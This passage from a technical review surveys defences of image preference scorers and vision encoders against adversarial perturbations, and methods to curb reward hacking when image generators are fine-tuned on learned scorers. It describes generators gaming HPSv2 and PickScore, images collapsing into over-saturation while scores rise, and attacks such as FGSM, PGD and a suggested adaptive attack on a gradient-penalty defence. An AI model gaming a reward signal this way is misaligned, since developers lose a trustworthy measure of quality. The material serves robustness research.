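where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original encoder. Training then reduces this distance. A developer could do the same with PickScore's image network without collecting any new preferences.

The original CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that its average accuracy over 14 datasets falls from 62.0% to 0.05% under AutoAttack with ε = 1/255. Fine-tuning on a small dataset improves robustness only slightly and greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), the most robust of several encoders fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet classified 5.0% of flower photographs correctly under ten steps of PGD with ε = 4/255. Its accuracy on unaltered flower photographs was 28.9%, compared with 65.4% for the original CLIP.

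Larger training runs do much better. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, put different encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and measured its accuracy on questions about images. They used 100 steps of Auto-PGD, then a stronger attack that tries several reference answers and repeats the search at higher numerical precision on the images where earlier attempts failed. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

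| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | Auto-PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| CLIP trained adversarially on web-scale data | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the language model | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The order of the last two stages matters. When Malik and colleagues trained the language model adversarially on top of ordinary CLIP, clean accuracy dropped to 36.5% and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero. HPSv3 and Arena's scorer also feed an image encoder's output into a language model, so retraining only their upper layers would probably not protect them.

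The number of steps in the training attack mattered less than it did for the small classifiers described earlier. Training on one-step attacks gave 27.3% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 30.2% for three steps and 29.8% for five. The one-step model's accuracy didn't collapse, though the model started from an encoder that was already robust.

These attacks are adaptive, because the defence consists only of the model's weights and the attacker differentiates through them. But the models answer questions, and preference scoring requires more stability than question answering. A dual encoder's score can change by at most T times the distance that the image vector moves. With T = 100, keeping the score within one point under every attack and for every prompt means keeping the vector within 0.01 of its original position, a turn of about 0.6 degrees. In Malik and colleagues' most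 robust model, the features of attacked and clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, or an angle of about 18 degrees. They measured this after the layer that feeds the language model, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to a dual encoder. But if PickScore's image vector turned 18 degrees straight towards the text vector, a score of 22 would rise to about 51.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used CLIP encoders with unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning to rate how similar two images look. Without further training, the encoders outperformed existing metrics and stayed accurate under attack. This is probably the closest to a test of a preference scorer, and it suggests that adversarial training need not ruin a model's agreement with human judgement. However, similarity is easier to predict than preference and involves no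 prompt.

Adversarial training can also change how a successful attack alters the image. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) used PGD to make vision-language models answer "Cube" when shown a football. On ordinary LLaVA-1.5, PGD added noise-like patterns that left the ball round, but on a version with web-scale adversarial training, it made the ball itself look more like a cube. If a preference scorer were that robust, the easiest way to raise its score might be to improve the picture, in which case the higher score would be correct.

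### A penalty on the gradient

By the argument behind FGSM, an attacker with an L-infinity budget can change a score by about ε‖g‖₁. Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, trained image-quality models to keep ‖g‖₁ small. Penalising it directly would mean backpropagating through backpropagation, which is slow for large networks. They approximated it with a small FGSM step of size h and added this term to the training loss:

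λ · ((f(x + h · sign(g)) − f(x)) / h)²

Here f is the quality model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example of the moon and the cow, ‖g‖₁ was 96 and the attack raised the wrong image's score from 21 to 24. If training had cut ‖g‖₁ to 32, the same attack would have raised the score by one point to 22, tying it with the correct image.

The next table gives results for four models on photographs from the LIVEC dataset, without and with the penalty. The change in score is the root mean square on a scale normalised to 100 points. The last column is the rank correlation between scores before and after FGSM.

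| Model | Clean rank correlation with human ratings | Score change under FGSM | Rank correlation, before and after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 → 0.859 | 19.2 → 7.9 | 0.04 → 0.94 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 → 0.856 | 32.8 → 19.1 | −0.33 → 0.23 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 → 0.820 | 48.1 → 37.0 | −0.43 → −0.43 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 → 0.871 | 15.5 → 6.6 | 0.43 → 0.88 |

The penalty reduced the score changes of all four models with a small loss of clean accuracy. It preserved the ranking well for two of them. LinearityIQA's scores changed less, but the attack still partly reversed their order. A smaller h reduced DBCNN's score change from 19.1 to 7.4, but also lowered its clean correlation from 0.856 to 0.788.

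Most of this evidence comes from FGSM, and resisting FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that limits visible differences, and it still moved LinearityIQA's scores by 80.9 points with the penalty in place. An iterative FGSM attack on HyperIQA moved the defended version's scores less than the undefended version's at every strength they tested. They didn't design an attack for this defence. An obvious candidate would start away from the original image, because the penalty flattens the score near the image and may leave steeper slopes further out. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their h of 0.01 is about 2.6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

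Nobody seems to have tried the penalty on a preference scorer, where a smaller ‖g‖₁ would not necessarily mean more robustness. Halving the scale T halves ‖g‖₁, but it also halves every score gap between images, so an attacker needs the same perturbation to reverse the ranking of a pair. The Bradley–Terry loss discourages shrinking T because a smaller T makes the predicted preferences less confident. Even so, a tester should compare ‖g‖₁ with the usual gap between scores.

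### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the weights alone. It runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise, and combines the answers. For a classifier, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that the combined answer can't change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

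Because a score has no classes, *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) uses median smoothing, which takes the median of the noisy scores. Under a perturbation of length ε, this median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the noisy scores for the unaltered image. If ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The median also works for scores without a fixed range, such as ImageReward's, whereas guarantees for the mean assume bounded scores.

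Such a guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including adaptive ones, but the radius is tiny compared with the usual attack budgets. On a 224 by 224 image, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 12. With σ = 0.25, already heavy noise, the 31st and 69th percentiles cover perturbations only up to an L2 norm of 0.125, about 1% of that. Covering the full budget with the same percentiles would require a σ of about 24, which is 24 times the whole range of pixel values.

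The noise also interferes with the task. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) notes that smoothing lowers accuracy because the model has to score noisy versions of each input. Shumitskaya and colleagues add that noise hides fine textures and compression artefacts, which a quality model needs to detect. Noise probably interferes with preference scorers too, since people dislike visible noise.

FS-IQA adds noise to the features that the network extracts from the image. The network processes the image once, and only a small scoring module processes the 2,000 noisy copies of the features. Shumitskaya and colleagues report correlations with human ratings up to 30.9% higher than those of earlier certified defences. They convert the noise in the features into a limit on pixel changes by dividing by the largest factor by which a linear approximation of the network can stretch a perturbation. The network itself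 is not linear, so this limit is an estimate, not a strict guarantee.

Smoothing the features would not change a dual encoder's score. If t and v are the text and image features and e is zero-mean Gaussian noise, the median of t · (v + e) is t · v, the original score. Smoothing could help only a scorer with a nonlinear network after the features, such as ImageReward.

Adding noise without any guarantee takes less computation. Malik and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, and it raised accuracy under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the robust encoders. It remained effective even when the attacker averaged gradients over noisy copies. But they state that the benefit doesn't extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker, and they recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know how the image will be processed. Publishing a scorer's preprocessing code removes that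 protection.

Random noise during training, which Ban and colleagues used for Arena's scorer, is weaker still as a defence, because random changes mostly cancel out.

### When training acts like an attack

A developer who fine-tunes a generator on a preference score isn't trying to fool anyone, but some methods use the same gradient as FGSM and PGD. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels of a generated image, and let K be the matrix of derivatives of those pixels with respect to the generator's weights. The gradient for the weights is

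Kᵀg

An attacker would add the signs of g to one image, whereas fine-tuning changes weights that affect every image the generator makes. Multiplying by Kᵀ removes pixel patterns that small changes to the weights can't produce. Fine-tuning also has no ε, because the new image doesn't have to resemble an original. The generator can raise its score by drawing a completely different picture, which may really be better.

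In a 2023 human evaluation, Xu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a version fine-tuned on ImageReward. People preferred the fine-tuned version in 58.4% of comparisons on real users' prompts. Its average ImageReward score was 0.50 points higher, for which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 62% preference rate. When Xu and colleagues instead picked the best of 64 images by ImageReward, the lead was 1.23 points, the predicted rate was 77%, and the actual rate was 73.3%. Averages over many prompts allow only a rough comparison, but in both cases most of the predicted improvement was real.

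Longer or stronger optimisation can break this link. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator's HPSv2 score kept rising during GRPO training while its images collapsed into severe over-saturation at around step 160. Another generator, trained on UnifiedReward, drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. *Pref-GRPO* attributes the collapse to GRPO's amplification of tiny gaps between scores. GRPO divides the differences between scores in a group by their standard deviation, so scores of 21.70, 21.71 and 21.72 have the same effect as 21, 22 and 23. FGSM, which unlike GRPO uses the scorer's gradient, similarly treats a tiny gradient entry like a large one.

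Stopping early avoids the worst images but doesn't remove the cause, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out. Ban and colleagues add a separate penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they have observed, but this penalty can't cover kinds they haven't seen.

### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), builds on the correlations described earlier, −0.802 and −0.669, between HPSv2's sharpness and the ratings from PickScore and ImageReward. If sharp regions of the score are unreliable, training should favour images whose score stays high when something changes slightly. They considered retraining the scorer to be robust but judged it impractical, because it would need a larger model and more labelled data. RSA-FT changes the generator's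 training instead:

1. Generate an image x for a prompt.
2. Compute the gradient g of the HPSv2 score for that image, and set δ = −ρ · g / ‖g‖₂. Adding δ lowers the score.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the generator's weights, and move the weights by a distance ρ_w in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Generate the image again with the moved weights, add δ, and compute the gradient of the score.
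5. Use that gradient to update the original weights.

Step 2 is the one-step attack that Kim and Sim also used to measure sharpness. Step 3 comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding weights that still perform well when changed slightly. They tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for both distances and chose 0.01.

Suppose one image scores 30 but falls to 26 after the perturbation, while another scores 29 and falls only to 28. Ordinary training favours the first image, while RSA-FT favours the second. In separate tests, perturbing only the image or only the weights also helped, but perturbing both worked best.

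The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of prompts, before and after adding RSA-FT to four existing ways of training on HPSv2. Before any of this training, the generator scored 23.57, 20.55 and −0.069 on the three scorers.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
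| Reward Feedback Learning | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 1.452 or 0.903 |

For the last entry, the paper's table gives 1.452 and its text gives 0.903.

RSA-FT helps AlignProp most. AlignProp alone pushed PickScore below the untrained generator's level, but adding RSA-FT raised it to nearly a point above that level. For the other methods, RSA-FT raises PickScore by between 0.01 and 0.24, which moves the predicted preference from 50% to at most 56%. AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score also rose by seven points, so RSA-FT may have helped partly by improving the optimisation, not only by preventing reward hacking.

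Results on newer generators were mixed. On SDXL, RSA-FT raised the HPSv2.1 score of Reward Feedback Learning by 1.45 points and that of DRTune by 1.38, compared with 0.86 and 0.64 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For Stable Diffusion 3, the paper lists the same two gains, but its scores differ by only 0.21 and 0.55. PickScore on that model barely changed, from 22.40 before any fine-tuning to 22.41 after fine-tuning with RSA-FT.

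Nearly all this evidence comes from other learned scorers, which can share HPSv2's weaknesses. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images generated with and without RSA-FT, using SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. People preferred the RSA-FT images for their appearance in 57% to 65% of comparisons, and for how well they matched the prompt in 57% to 68%. Kim and Sim describe the study as too small for definitive conclusions.

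RSA-FT never changes HPSv2's weights, so FGSM and PGD work on the scorer exactly as before. As a defence against its own generator, RSA-FT is tested adaptively, because the generator trains on the perturbed score. But the generator might learn to produce images where a single gradient step misses the drop in score, as classifiers do in catastrophic overfitting. The perturbation is also very small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 on a 512 by 512 image can be about 2,800 times as long, so a score that is flat over the distance RSA-FT covers could still be steep further away.

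### Constraining the noise or retraining the scorer

Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, keep the generator and the scorer fixed and optimise only the noise from which an image starts. Repeated gradient steps can give this noise a structure that random noise doesn't have, and the generator then produces artefacts. Earlier methods add a penalty for unusual noise, but optimisation can still produce such noise when the gain in score outweighs the penalty.

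Hwang and Sung project the gradient onto a set of noise-like vectors before each step. They convert the gradient into frequencies and divide these into blocks of 16. In every block, they fix the sum of the magnitudes at about 14.2 and the sum of their squares at 16, the values expected for Gaussian noise. This stops any one frequency from dominating. In their experiments, they also projected the noise. The procedure resembles PGD, except that it keeps the noise typical of a Gaussian rather than keeping the image close to its original, so the image can change freely.

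With the generator FLUX, 200 steps raised the Aesthetic Score, a learned rating of visual appeal, from 5.99 to 8.91, while earlier methods reached at most 7.13 in the same number of steps. PickScore, which was not optimised, went from 0.219 to 0.220. These values are raw cosines, which supports the earlier estimate of a scale near 100. The stable PickScore suggests that the images didn't get worse, but it isn't evidence that they got better, because a gain of 0.1 points on the usual scale predicts that people would prefer the optimised image only 52% of the time. Hwang and Sung judged the results with other learned scorers, so the large rise in Aesthetic Score could still be partly hacking that PickScore doesn't detect.

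Adv-GRPO, the method introduced in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, updates the scorer, PickScore, during training. It compares the generator's images with reference images that a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, made for the same prompts. When the generator's average PickScore exceeds that of the references, the method treats this as a sign of hacking. It then retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two groups apart, and the generator trains on the updated scorer. "Adversarial" refers to training the generator and scorer against each other. The method doesn't compute small pixel perturbations, and the paper doesn't test whether the retrained PickScore resists them.

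Adv-GRPO's human evaluation is stronger than those of the other two methods. Twelve expert evaluators made 12,000 judgements across the paper's comparisons. Ordinary GRPO training had raised PickScore to 22.82, for a predicted preference of 75%, yet the evaluators rated its images lower in quality than the original generator's. Adv-GRPO reached almost the same PickScore, 22.78, and won 70% of the quality comparisons against ordinary GRPO. The more usual remedy, a penalty on drifting from the original generator, held PickScore down to 21.84. Some of PickScore's bias remained, since Adv-GRPO still tended to sacrifice image quality to make images more attractive.

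The paper's best results came from replacing PickScore. A version of Adv-GRPO instead used DINO, a vision model trained without preference data, with a small added network that learned to recognise the reference images. The generator trained this way had an average PickScore of 21.90, nearly a point below that of the generator trained on PickScore with ordinary GRPO. From that gap, PickScore would predict that people prefer its images only 28% of the time, but evaluators chose them 93.5% of the time in the quality comparison.
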